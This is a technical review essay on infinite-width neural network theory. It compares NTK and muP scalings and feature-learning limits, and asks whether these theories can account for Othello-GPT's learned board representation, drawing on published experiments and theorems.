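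The change in the output has three parts, which come from the change in the activations, the change in the output weights, and the product of the two changes. Under the NTK scaling, the product vanishes as width grows. Under muP, it is zero on the first step of this example, since u and v start uncorrelated, but it contributes from the second step on. What the network learns next then depends on the features it has already learned, a dependence that no fixed kernel can reproduce.

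The default settings of common software, like the NTK scaling, prevent feature learning at infinite width. In this standard parametrization all multipliers are 1, the hidden and output weights start with variance 1/n, and every layer has the same learning rate. Yang and Hu find that, in a network with two hidden layers, a learning rate of order n^(−c) changes the output by an amount of order n^(1−c) in one step. To keep the output finite, the learning rate must shrink like 1/n, and then the features stay fixed during training. muP divides the output by an extra √n, which allows a constant learning rate, and enlarges the first layer's updates, which would otherwise vanish. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) limits its claim that the standard parametrization fails to mean squared error.

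### The Dynamical Dichotomy theorem

Yang and Hu prove that these scalings have only two kinds of useful infinite-width limit. They combine the exponents into one number, where "out" marks the output layer:

r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min over hidden layers of (2a_l + δ_l)

Here δ_l is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others. Training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by an amount of order n^(−r). For the one-layer network, the NTK scaling gives r = ½ + 0 − 1 + 1 = ½, and muP gives r = 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. If r were negative, the activations would diverge as n grows.

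The theorem applies to scalings that are stable (activations and outputs stay finite as n grows) and nontrivial (training changes the function). Under every such scaling, the infinite-width network either learns features (r = 0) or follows kernel gradient descent (r > 0), but not both. In the kernel case, a step on training example x′ changes the output on x in proportion to K(x, x′), and K stays the same throughout training.

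The proof assumes stochastic gradient descent, a fixed number of training steps as width grows, and either tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU as the activation function. The theorem fails without a nonlinearity. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer learns features and still follows a fixed kernel when only its first layer is trained.

The dichotomy rules out some compromises. No scaling in the family has a limit that consists of the NTK plus higher-order corrections. Yang and Hu prove that features change if and only if the similarities between inputs do, so the features can't rotate while all those similarities stay the same. St-Arnaud and colleagues call the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes "overly simplistic" and point to layer-wide movement. That movement doesn't create a third kind of limit, because its relative effect on similarities vanishes as width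 grows.

A feature-learning limit also has no random component. Its output is zero everywhere before training, and different random initializations lead to the same trained function, so the Bayesian interpretation available for the Gaussian-process limit does not apply.

In the theorem, a scaling counts as feature learning if the activations change appreciably for some training sequence, at some step, on some input. This doesn't guarantee that they change on the task of interest, or that the change is useful. Finite networks can also fall between the two limits. Yang and Hu note that in a toy model with a large learning rate, a network can leave the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of its width.

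### A distribution of neurons that moves

With infinitely many neurons, a sum over neurons becomes an average over a distribution. For one hidden layer with a single input x, each neuron is a point with coordinates U, its incoming weight, and V, its rescaled output weight. The output is the average of V φ(Ux) over all the points, where φ is the nonlinearity. If χ is the derivative of the loss on the current example, a training step with learning rate 1 moves every point by the same rule:

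V → V − χ φ(Ux)

U → U − χ x V φ′(Ux)

This is the mean-field limit. A neuron's movement depends on its own position and on χ, which summarizes the whole network's error. In the linear example above, the points start as a round cloud, and one step stretches it along the diagonal, which raises the correlation to 0.8.

Earlier mathematicians derived this limit in continuous time. Yang and Hu keep the discrete steps of ordinary training and extend the approach to deeper networks. Several earlier extensions started with much smaller weights than usual between hidden layers, and Yang and Hu argue that such networks can get stuck at their initial function. muP keeps these weights at their usual size, but this makes the mathematics harder because each random weight matrix appears in both the forward and the backward pass, and the calculation has to track the resulting correlations.

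Because the distribution moves, detectors that were almost absent at initialization can become common. In the earlier example of a target that is a weighted sum of 60 independent inputs, fewer than one random neuron in 10²¹ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the target, positive or negative. Suppose a linear muP network trains on this target, with incoming weights of variance 1/60 and output weights of variance 1. One gradient step, averaged over all possible inputs, adds the target's weights, multiplied by an amount proportional to the neuron's output weight, to each neuron's incoming weights. Neurons with large output weights therefore turn furthest towards the target. If the learning rate is just large enough for the network to match the target after this step, about 4% of the neurons become detectors.

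The NTK network can also match the target in one step, but its detectors remain about as rare as before. A kernel machine could easily learn such a simple target, so the example shows only that rarity at initialization is no obstacle once features can move. The gradient still has to point towards the detector, as it does here from the first step. For the colour of an Othello disc, gradient descent would have to build the detector from simpler features over several layers.

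### Word embeddings and a test on handwriting

Yang and Hu tested the difference on Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector, or embedding, for each word. Each word has its own input coordinate (a one-hot encoding). The network takes the average of the encodings of the words around a gap in a text and learns to distinguish the missing word from words drawn at random. It has one linear hidden layer, and a word's embedding is that layer's output when the word is the only input.

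They trained on text8 (the first 100 million characters of a cleaned 2006 copy of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words) and on fil9 (a larger sample from the same source, with a vocabulary of 142,276 words). They then tested the embeddings on analogies such as "what is to queen as man is to woman?" The model computes man − woman + queen and answers with the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result, excluding the three words in the question.

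Because the network is linear, its infinite-width muP limit is equivalent to a finite calculation. Every weight vector remains a combination of the initial random vectors, so the calculation only has to track the coefficients, which takes a hidden layer twice the size of the vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of analogies each model solved.

| Model | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| NTK or Gaussian-process limit | 0.0 | 0.0 |
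| muP, width 256 | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| muP, width 1,024 | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| muP, infinite width | 43.31 | 56.45 |

Yang and Hu also plotted the embeddings of large American cities and states along the first two principal components. In the NTK limit, cities and states were mixed together at random. In a network of width 64, they had begun to separate, and in the infinite muP network they formed distinct groups. Nobody had labelled any word as a city or a state, so this grouping, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board, came from predicting what fits in a sequence.

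The NTK scores zero because of the design, as St-Arnaud and colleagues object. Yang and Hu derived this score from the network's embeddings, which are frozen and unrelated to one another, so the model picks a word at random and is right about once in 71,288 tries on text8. The extra ReLU layer that St-Arnaud and colleagues suggest wouldn't help much, but a kernel could do far better if its inputs already contained information about meaning, such as counts of neighbouring words.

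The NTK network may have learned something about words even though it scores zero, because training still shifts each embedding slightly, in a way that depends on the text. The random starting embeddings drown out these shifts, and subtracting them from the trained embeddings might recover some of the similarities between words.

Their second experiment is a fairer test because its inputs are images and one of its kernels comes from a ReLU network. It uses Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. The model gets one labelled drawing of each of five characters and must classify new drawings of them, so guessing would score 20%. Before this test, a procedure called MAML trains the model on many similar tasks to find starting weights that adapt quickly.

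The infinite-width muP network reached 66.4% even though it was linear, compared with 47.8% for the ReLU network's NTK and 41.7% for the linear kernel. A muP network with only eight hidden neurons scored 64.5%. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining is useless in the NTK limit if the new task discards the old output layer, but this experiment kept the output weights, so the kernel could have benefited from pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that learned features can matter more than a nonlinearity, but it doesn't show how a deeper kernel, or one designed for images, would have done.

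### Targets that become learnable in stages

Several theorems show that feature learning can beat the NTK on particular problems. Yang and Hu cite a 2020 result by Chizat and Bach for networks with one hidden layer. The mean-field limit can learn low-dimensional linear structure in the data, with a generalization guarantee that doesn't weaken as the input dimension grows. The NTK limit can't do this. In the same year, Li, Ma and Zhang proved a gap between finite networks and the NTK by showing that the finite networks approximate a kind of infinite-width feature learner. Malach and colleagues also showed that gradient descent learns biased parities that kernels of reasonable size do not.

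A staircase function shows how features can help. Let the input be 60 fair bits, each +1 or −1, and let the target be

y = x_a + x_a x_b + x_a x_b x_c + …

up to a product of ten bits. The learner doesn't know which bits these are. Take a hidden neuron φ(u·x) with small random weights. The push on weight uᵢ is proportional to the average of y xᵢ φ′(u·x), and one can expand φ′ in powers of u·x to see which weights grow.

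1. The constant term gives the average of y xᵢ, which is 1 for bit a and 0 for every other bit. So u_a grows first.
2. The next term gives u_a times the average of y x_a xᵢ, which is 1 only for bit b. Since u_a is now large, u_b grows.
3. The term after that pushes u_c in proportion to u_a u_b, and so on up the staircase.

As the network learns the early terms, they disappear from its error, but the resulting weights remain and allow it to learn the later terms. For the ten-bit parity without the lower steps, the gradient on each hidden bit's weight is proportional to the product of the other nine weights. If these start at about 0.13, the product is about 10⁻⁸.

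The first step of the staircase also needs little data. With 10,000 examples, the average of y xᵢ is close to 1 for bit a and typically within 0.03 of zero for irrelevant bits. But the NTK of a fully connected network treats all bits alike, and both values of each bit alike, so the counting bound from the section on kernels applies. Each of the ten terms accounts for a tenth of the target's variance. With 1.2 billion examples, such a kernel could capture at best the first seven terms and about three tenths of the eighth, or 73% of the variance.

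This calculation is a sketch that omits smaller terms in the expansion and doesn't prove that the whole network converges. But it suggests why Othello could be easier for a feature learner than a parity of the same length. Othello-GPT predicts the next move at every point in a game, so its training includes short openings with one or two flips as well as long games in which each flip depends on earlier ones. Features that handle the openings could make the later flips learnable. Nobody has shown that the Othello board has this staircase structure.

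### Transformers with infinitely many heads

Yang and Hu define muP for any architecture their mathematics can express, including transformers, but they do the calculations only for fully connected networks. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) derives feature-learning limits for transformers in which the attention layers also change throughout training.

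An attention head computes how much one position draws on another by taking the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key, each with N entries. Transformers usually divide this product by √N, which is the right scaling when keys and queries are random and unrelated. muP divides it by N. Bordelon and colleagues tried keeping √N but making smaller updates to keys and queries, which worked about as well in vision transformers of finite size. But they show that with this approach, the gradients after two or more steps diverge as N grows, so under stochastic gradient descent only division by N gives an infinite-N limit.

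In that limit, all heads in a layer become identical. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the trend in vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images. With division by N, the variance between heads fell like 1/N². Identical heads would be a serious limitation for Othello, where Hazineh and colleagues found heads that attend almost entirely to one player's moves. If a layer needs one such head for each player, the infinite-N limit can't provide both.

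Bordelon and colleagues therefore also keep N fixed and let the number of heads go to infinity. The heads then behave like neurons in the mean-field limit. Each is a draw from a distribution that changes during training, so different heads can do different things. This limit looks more suitable for modelling Othello-GPT, although that network has only eight heads per layer, with 64 dimensions each. The analysis also holds training time, dataset size and sequence length fixed as the model grows.

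### Do finite networks approach the limit?

Atanasov and colleagues compared the NTK and muP scalings on CIFAR-10 by widening an image network from width 64 with all other settings fixed. As the network widened, test loss rose under the NTK scaling but fell under muP. The muP result matches the usual experience that larger networks do better.

They also report that muP networks of practical size come close to their infinite-width limit. On CIFAR-5M, ImageNet and the Wikitext-103 text dataset, networks that were wide enough had matching loss curves and matching outputs on individual test examples. The similarities between images in the last layer of a ResNet and the attention weights of a transformer trained on text also agreed across widths. This evidence is the most relevant to world representations because it concerns what the networks encode as well as how accurate they are.

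Narrower networks still differed from the limit in two ways. Their results depended on the random initialization, and they had a systematic bias that remained after averaging over many initializations. The bias was usually larger, so widening one network helped more than averaging several narrow ones.

However, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) observes that instead of muP, most developers still use the standard parametrization, whose infinite-width limit is a kernel when the learning rate is small enough. The paper suggests that practical networks learn features anyway because they have finite width and take larger steps than the limit allows. If so, the muP limit may describe an ordinary network such as Othello-GPT better than the limit of the network's own parametrization.

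Researchers have tested muP on much larger transformers than Othello-GPT, mainly to see whether a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also suits a wide one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and a later empirical study on models with up to 10 billion. It also credits Yang and Littwin with extending the theory to Adam in 2023, and Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths. Hayou's proof appeared in 2026 and covers only linear networks. Successful transfer suggests that networks of different widths train in similar ways, but it isn't direct evidence of what they represent.

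muP sets its learning rates by assuming that updates line up with activations, which is also in dispute. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large 2024 study that questioned this assumption and found another scaling that worked at least as well. It also describes a 2026 paper that argues the assumption is wrong during training. Weaker alignment would change the best learning rates for wide networks but would not restore the kernel regime, since the alternative scaling isn't a kernel limit either.

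No published work appears to derive a world representation from any of these limits for Othello or another state-tracking task. The calculation takes an enormous amount of compute. For a network with a simple quadratic nonlinearity, the exact muP limit after t steps involves polynomials whose degree grows like 2^t, which is about a million after 20 steps. Yang and Hu therefore compared their nonlinear limits with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for only a few steps, and used linear networks for the longer experiments. A linear network could learn which Othello tiles are empty, because that is a linear function of the move list, but it could not compute the colours of the discs.

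## The objection that independent neurons cannot build a world model

Under muP, training can turn a rare detector into a common one, so the rare-feature argument doesn't apply. Zach Furman raised another objection in the August 2023 discussion that also applies to feature-learning limits (his side of the exchange is in *All of Zach Furman's Comments + Replies*). He argued that infinite-width theories treat a layer's neurons as independent draws from one distribution. The neurons are then interchangeable, and none can adjust to what another particular neuron does. Furman doubted that such a layer could represent a board.

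His description of the theories is roughly right. Yang and Hu write that in a wide network every activation vector has "roughly iid coordinates, at any time during training" (iid means independent and identically distributed). Each neuron starts with its own random weights, and the rest of the network affects it only through averages over a huge number of neurons. In the mean-field update rule, for example, the neurons share only χ, the derivative of the loss. In an infinite layer, no single neuron can noticeably change χ, so knowing one neuron's path through training doesn't help predict another's.

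### Reading a board from interchangeable neurons

Furman first argued that a permutation-invariant linear probe can't recover the board. Such a probe gives the same result however we shuffle the neurons, so it must weight them all equally. It can therefore measure only the layer's total activation, which isn't enough to recover 64 tiles.

But researchers don't use probes of this kind. Another participant, who posts as interstice, replied with the five-pixel example mentioned earlier, in which each neuron copies one randomly chosen pixel. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons, about 200 copy each pixel. The total activation is roughly 200 times the sum of the pixels, which doesn't reveal the third pixel's value. A probe that puts a weight of 1/200 on the 200 or so neurons that copy the third pixel, and zero on the others, recovers it.

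The probe can do this because the researcher fits it to one network after the random draw. By then each neuron has a definite role, even though every neuron had the same chance of getting that role. If someone shuffled the neurons, the researcher could shuffle the probe's weights in the same way and get the same reading. A different random draw would need a new probe. The only risk is that at least one pixel has no neuron copying it. The probability of this is about 6% with 20 neurons and negligible with 1,000.

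Furman called this a good point and narrowed his claim. He now said that any structure the network learns must be unaffected by shuffling its neurons, though he wasn't sure of the details. He agreed that a linear probe could find the board if board detectors became reasonably common and encoded the board linearly, but he doubted that identically distributed neurons could express anything as complicated as a board detector.

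It's hard to see why independent neurons couldn't build a world model. "Identically distributed" means only that every neuron has the same chance of taking each role, and the distribution can contain as many roles as the task requires. The pixel layer already has five roles. How complicated a role can be depends on the layers below and on training, not on whether the neurons share a distribution.

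*Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) examines such roles in networks whose weights are random samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. The posterior treats all neurons alike, but in simulations individual neurons still specialized, and each kept its role as the sampling continued.

### A layer in which at most two neurons fire

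Furman considered independence the more fundamental problem. His example was a layer in which at most two neurons are active on any input from some set. He argued that independent neurons can't represent this, and that many of the circuits researchers find in networks need similar coordination.

Suppose the layer has 100 neurons and exactly two fire on every input. If we replaced them with independent neurons that each fire with probability 2%, an average of two would still fire.

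| Neurons firing on one input | Coordinated layer | Independent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 13% |
| 1 | never | 27% |
| 2 | always | 27% |
| 3 or more | never | 32% |

The independent layer exceeds the limit on about a third of inputs. For 100 inputs on which the neurons' responses are unrelated, the chance that it stays within the limit on all of them is about 10⁻¹⁷. Making the neurons less active reduces violations, but to get them down to one in a thousand, the average number of active neurons has to fall to about 0.19, and then 83% of inputs activate no neurons.

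Furman is right about this layer. However, an infinite layer can't contain a rule about two individual neurons, because two neurons are a vanishing share of it. The natural counterpart is a rule about the fraction of neurons of each type, which independent draws can satisfy. Suppose a third of an infinite layer detects "mine" on D5, a third detects "yours" and a third detects "empty". On every board position, exactly one third of the neurons fire, and a "mine" detector never fires together with a "yours" detector. The neurons are still independent draws, because knowing one neuron's type doesn't help predict another's. Their roles are drawn independently, but those roles can make their activity across inputs as closely related as the task requires.

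"Roughly independent" is also a weaker condition than it sounds. In the coordinated layer of 100 neurons, the correlation between any two neurons is only −1/99. If a larger layer of n neurons had exactly 2% firing on every input, the correlation would be −1/(n − 1), which vanishes as n grows. Any two neurons, or any other fixed number of them, would then look independent even though the total number firing never changed. So a theorem that a few neurons become independent in the limit neither describes coordination across a wide finite layer nor rules it out.

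### Copying a small network into an infinite one

In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) give a general method for turning rules about neurons into rules about shares. They replace each neuron in a small network with many near-copies and adjust the weights so that the output stays almost the same. If we copy each neuron of the 100-neuron layer 10,000 times, 20,000 of the million neurons fire on every input. If we instead drew the million neurons independently from the 100 types, the number firing would typically differ from 20,000 by only about 140, or 0.7%.

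Vaintrob and Hänni use this construction to compare what finite and infinite networks can learn. Their Bayesian learner starts with a distribution over random weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. If a random network of width N fits the target with probability about e^(−Ns), then s measures the target's complexity per neuron. The copying construction implies that s is moderate whenever a small network can compute the target. Conversely, if s is moderate, they can pick a limited number of neurons from the infinite network to build a small one that gives nearly the same output on every input.

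They conclude that the infinite network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples exactly when a polynomial-size network with polynomial-size weights can compute it. ("Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits.) At least in this setting, independent neurons don't reduce the range of learnable functions.

However, the theorem covers only fully connected networks of fixed depth whose inputs are uniformly random bits, whereas Othello-GPT is a transformer and legal games are far from uniform. The theorem also concerns the network's output and doesn't determine what the hidden layers encode. The biggest gap is between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent. Small networks can compute parities, so by this theorem the Bayesian learner can learn them from a polynomial number of examples, but ordinary training often can't. Vaintrob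 and Hänni say they don't claim that training finds their solutions. Their result is a good answer to the claim that independent neurons can't express a circuit, but it leaves open whether training would build one.

Their analysis also qualifies the objection's premise that neurons are independent. Even at infinite width, the Bayesian limit can be a mixture of several solutions, and the neurons are independent only within each solution. Suppose the data allowed one solution that tracks "mine" and "yours" and another that tracks black and white. We could then learn from a single neuron which solution the network had adopted, and therefore something about all the other neurons.

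### Corrections for finite width

Neurons in a finite layer are correlated even before training. Given the activations in the layer below, each neuron's weighted sum is an independent Gaussian draw whose variance is the average squared activation in that lower layer. When the lower layer is finite, this average is random, and all the neurons above share it. If it is high, they all tend to have larger activations.

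In a linear network with n neurons per layer, scaled so that the mean squared activation is one, the correlation between the squared activations of two neurons is about 1/n, and each further layer adds about another 1/n. After eight layers of 512 neurons, the correlation is about 8/512, or 1.6%.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, start from infinite width and calculate corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. In their account, representation learning occurs only at finite width, and deviations from the infinite-width limit grow with the ratio of depth to width. Furman conceded that such corrections might allow, in a limited way, the structure he had in mind.

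Correlations of order 1/n can strongly affect a layer of n neurons, because the number of pairs grows like n². If 100 independent neurons each fire with probability 2%, the number firing has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.96. A correlation of −1/99 between every pair reduces the variance to zero, so exactly two neurons always fire. A theory that includes correlations of order 1/n could therefore describe such a coordinated layer, although someone would still have to show that training produces one.

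These corrections have a serious weakness for studying world representations. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that the leading corrections to the NTK are accurate when feature learning is weak but can give wrong predictions when it is very strong. Feature learning is probably strong in Othello-GPT. Training cut the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes from about 26% to 1.7%, and a small correction to random features seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

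A correction can also start from a limit in which features already change. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculate how finite-width networks vary around such a limit from one random initialization to another. For networks of width n, the variation is of order 1/√n, or about 4% at a width of 512, and the calculation doesn't require feature learning to be weak. They show that feature learning can reduce the variance of the final predictions in two-layer networks. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, the variance of the kernels can grow considerably from layer to layer. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that finite width significantly affected both the average course of training and its variability.

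A theory built on averages can also miss specialization. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) derives a theory of two-layer Bayesian networks under a scaling whose infinite-width limit is kernel regression. At finite width, the theory predicts that a network suddenly aligns with the target once it has enough data or little enough noise. The basic version estimates this point fairly well but greatly underestimates how much the network's predictions improve afterwards, because it omits a feedback process in which favouring the inputs that matter strengthens the network's preference for them. When Göring and colleagues added this process, keeping the mean-field approach, the theory matched the measured learning curves.

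### Sharing 512 dimensions

Limited width creates another problem that doesn't arise in an infinite layer. Suppose Othello-GPT had one neuron type for "mine" and one for "yours" on each of the 64 tiles, or 128 types in all. With 512 independent draws, each type would appear four times on average, but about two of the 128 would be missing. A layer would need about 1,200 neurons to have a 99% chance of including every type.

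The network can avoid such gaps by representing features as directions spread over many neurons. The board needs at most 128 directions, two for each tile, because the third label is determined by the other two. These would fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping. But the same activations must also carry the record of past moves, the latest flips, the predicted moves and the results of many partial rules. If there are more than 512 features, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

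We can estimate the cost of sharing by giving each feature a random direction and a value of +1 or −1. Suppose a later neuron reads one feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. The other features add noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/n), where k is the number of features active at once and n is the width. At a width of 512, the neuron would get the sign wrong this often:

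| Features active at once | Standard deviation of the noise | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| 128 | 0.50 | 2.2% |
| 256 | 0.71 | 7.8% |
| 512 | 1.00 | 16% |

A fitted probe can do better, because it can cancel the interference completely if the features' directions are linearly independent. Training can also arrange the directions so that they overlap less than random ones would. When Nanda and colleagues edited single tiles, the network's predictions had few errors, so any overlap between the tiles' directions probably does little harm.

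If the number of features stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, the noise disappears. With 50,000 neurons, even 512 active features would almost never produce a wrong sign. An infinite-width theory therefore gives no reason to expect a network to use fewer directions. The theory does limit how strong the features can be. In Vaintrob and Hänni's setting, the eigenvalues of a layer's kernel add up to at most one, so 128 equally strong features could each have an eigenvalue of at most 1/128. But a probe can still read a weak feature if nothing interferes with it.

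The closest recent work on how neurons in an infinitely wide layer are divided among features is *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Xodarev (2026). Xodarev claims that after long training with added noise, the active part of a two-layer network's neuron distribution consists of a limited number of types, and that the target determines this number. The claim needs independent checking, because the paper's regularized loss is infinite for any distribution concentrated on finitely many points, and the training noise should keep spreading the neurons out. Even if the claim holds, it describes many copies of a few detectors, which is almost the opposite of many features sharing a few hundred dimensions.

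No published infinite-width theory appears to derive this kind of sharing for a trained sequence model. A suitable limit would probably have to let the number of features grow in proportion to the width, so that the ratio k/n stayed fixed and the interference between features persisted at any width.

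## How far real networks depart from a fixed kernel, and kernels that learn

The empirical NTK is the kernel computed from a network's actual parameters. If a finite network trains in the kernel regime, this kernel should barely change from the start of training to the end. Several groups have checked this, mostly in image networks, and found that the kernel changes a great deal. In response, some theorists have kept the mathematics of kernels but allowed the kernel to be learned.

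### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the empirical NTK of ResNet20, a small image network, through 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices K and K′ as

S = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The distance is zero when one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores changes of scale. In the background section's example of a network with one hidden neuron, the kernel doubled during training, but this distance would have stayed at zero.

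ResNet20's kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then at a slower, steady speed. Fort and colleagues found the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown does not depend on lowering the learning rate during training, as developers usually do.

To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the network normally for some number of epochs, then linearized it and trained the linearized model. Models linearized after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error of those linearized at initialization. Models linearized after 30 to 90 epochs matched the fully trained network. In the first few epochs, ordinary training beat linearized training even at a very small learning rate, so large steps can't be the only reason the kernel description fails early in training.

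These results partly overstate how much the kernel had learned, because a model linearized at epoch 50 starts with the network's predictions at that point. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) removed this advantage by fitting the kernel starting from the zero function. The kernel of a fully trained network, fitted this way to the same training data, still came very close to the network's accuracy.

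Vyas and colleagues dispute the early slowdown. They plotted the kernel's test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error stayed nearly constant for about half an epoch, then fell along a straight line until epoch 32, when the network's training error dropped below 5%. The straight line means that each doubling of training time, whether from epoch 1 to 2 or from 16 to 32, cut the kernel's error by the same factor. On ordinary axes, the same curve drops steeply and then flattens. Vyas and colleagues point out that their measurements are compatible with the earlier ones. The two groups disagree about how to describe the kernel's movement, but both find that it moves throughout training.

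### The accuracy gap on harder tasks

In the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the post's author cited a study in which networks beat their own initial kernels by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet, and took this as a sign that the NTK breaks down on hard tasks. The figures match those in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, for which Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained two older image networks, LeNet and AlexNet, and compared each with its linearization at initialization. The table gives the test accuracies in percent. The last column, calculated from these, divides the linearized model's error rate by the network's.

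| Network and data | Trained network | Linearized | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 53.8 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider, same snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 1.4 |

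The figures quoted on LessWrong come from the widened networks. At ordinary widths, the gap on MNIST is 6 points, and the linearized LeNet does no better than logistic regression on the raw pixels.

Whether the gap grows with difficulty depends on how it is measured. On MNIST, both widened models are close to 100% accuracy, which leaves little room for a gap in percentage points. Measured as a ratio of errors, the gap is smallest on the snakes. The comparison between tasks is also uneven, because Samarin and colleagues widened LeNet by a factor of 60 but AlexNet by only 4, and they had only 500 test images of snakes.

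Some of the gap comes from poor fitting, as in Chizat and colleagues' lazy networks. The linearized LeNet reached only 42.9% accuracy on its own CIFAR-10 training images. It has about 60,000 parameters, but to fit those images exactly it would have to satisfy 500,000 equations, one for each of ten outputs on 50,000 images. For AlexNet, using a higher learning rate and a different weight decay for the linearized model narrowed the gap from about 25 points to 18. Samarin and colleagues also list a result by Arora and co-authors, who computed the exact infinite-width kernel of a 21-layer convolutional network. The kernel reached 77.1% on CIFAR-10, against 83.3% for the finite network. A fixed kernel suited to images can therefore come much closer to a finite network's accuracy than the linearized LeNet suggests.

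### What more data buys

A gap at one dataset size can shrink or reverse at another, so Vyas and colleagues measured how fast the error falls as the number of training examples n grows. In many cases the error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means the error falls faster with more data. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses, using the NTK scaling so that the network would become a kernel machine at infinite width.

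| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage across changes in width, learning rate and optimization method. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's advantage here comes from its finite width, since an infinitely wide version would have none.

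To test whether some training would let a kernel catch up, they took the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images, kept it fixed and fitted it to datasets of different sizes. Its β was only 0.103. A kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images was more accurate but had a β of 0.097. They also varied the number of images used to train the network, from about a thousand to about a million, and fitted each resulting kernel to 500 new images. The kernels kept improving up to the largest training set, so the network's features were still getting better at that size, even on a task with two classes.

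This is stronger evidence than a gap of a few points, although it comes from images with one label each. If Othello showed the same pattern, a fixed kernel would fall further behind Othello-GPT as the number of games grew.

### Learning rate, optimizer and depth

Architecture and width alone don't determine whether a network stays near its initial kernel. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained the same two-layer network in four ways from the same starting weights. The network had 1,500 hidden neurons and was trained on 2,000 examples, and the target depended mainly on one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input.

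| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Kernel's eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5.0 | 0.364 | Distribution unchanged |
| Gradient descent on small batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Distribution unchanged |
| Gradient descent on small batches | 22.0 | 0.238 | One stands apart |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large ones |
| Linearized network | | 0.319 | Fixed |

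With large steps, the outlier eigenvalue's eigenvector aligned with the target's hidden direction, so the network had learned the relevant feature. The network did no better than its linearization when the steps were small. Most transformers train with Adam or a variant, which is another reason to doubt that they stay near their initial kernels.

Greater depth can make training partly lazy again. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and some scalings multiply that result by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. *Don't be lazy* (2025) splits the effect of updating a layer into a part that is linear in the update and a nonlinear part, and shows that the ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part scales as L^(α−1). With α = ½ and 64 layers, that ratio is about one eighth. Only α = 1 keeps both parts at the same order as depth grows. *Learning Rate Transfer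 and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compares α = 0, ½ and 1, and reports that greater depth lowered the loss systematically only with α = 1. The layers' features still change under the other scalings, so the kernel isn't frozen as it is in NTK theory. But the loss results suggest that deep networks benefit from nonlinear learning in every layer.

### Measurements in transformers

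Measurements in transformers are fewer and mostly concern images. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks kernel-target alignment, the cosine similarity between the kernel matrix and a matrix that records which examples share a label. In a vision transformer, higher learning rates produced more alignment at the same training loss. Alignment tended to rise most while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, was falling.

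*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's kernel settles within 50 to 200 epochs and hardly changes over the rest of an 800-epoch run. This is not evidence for the kernel regime, because the kernel had time to adapt to the data before it settled. The measurement also covers only ten training examples, so it might miss later changes that affect other inputs.

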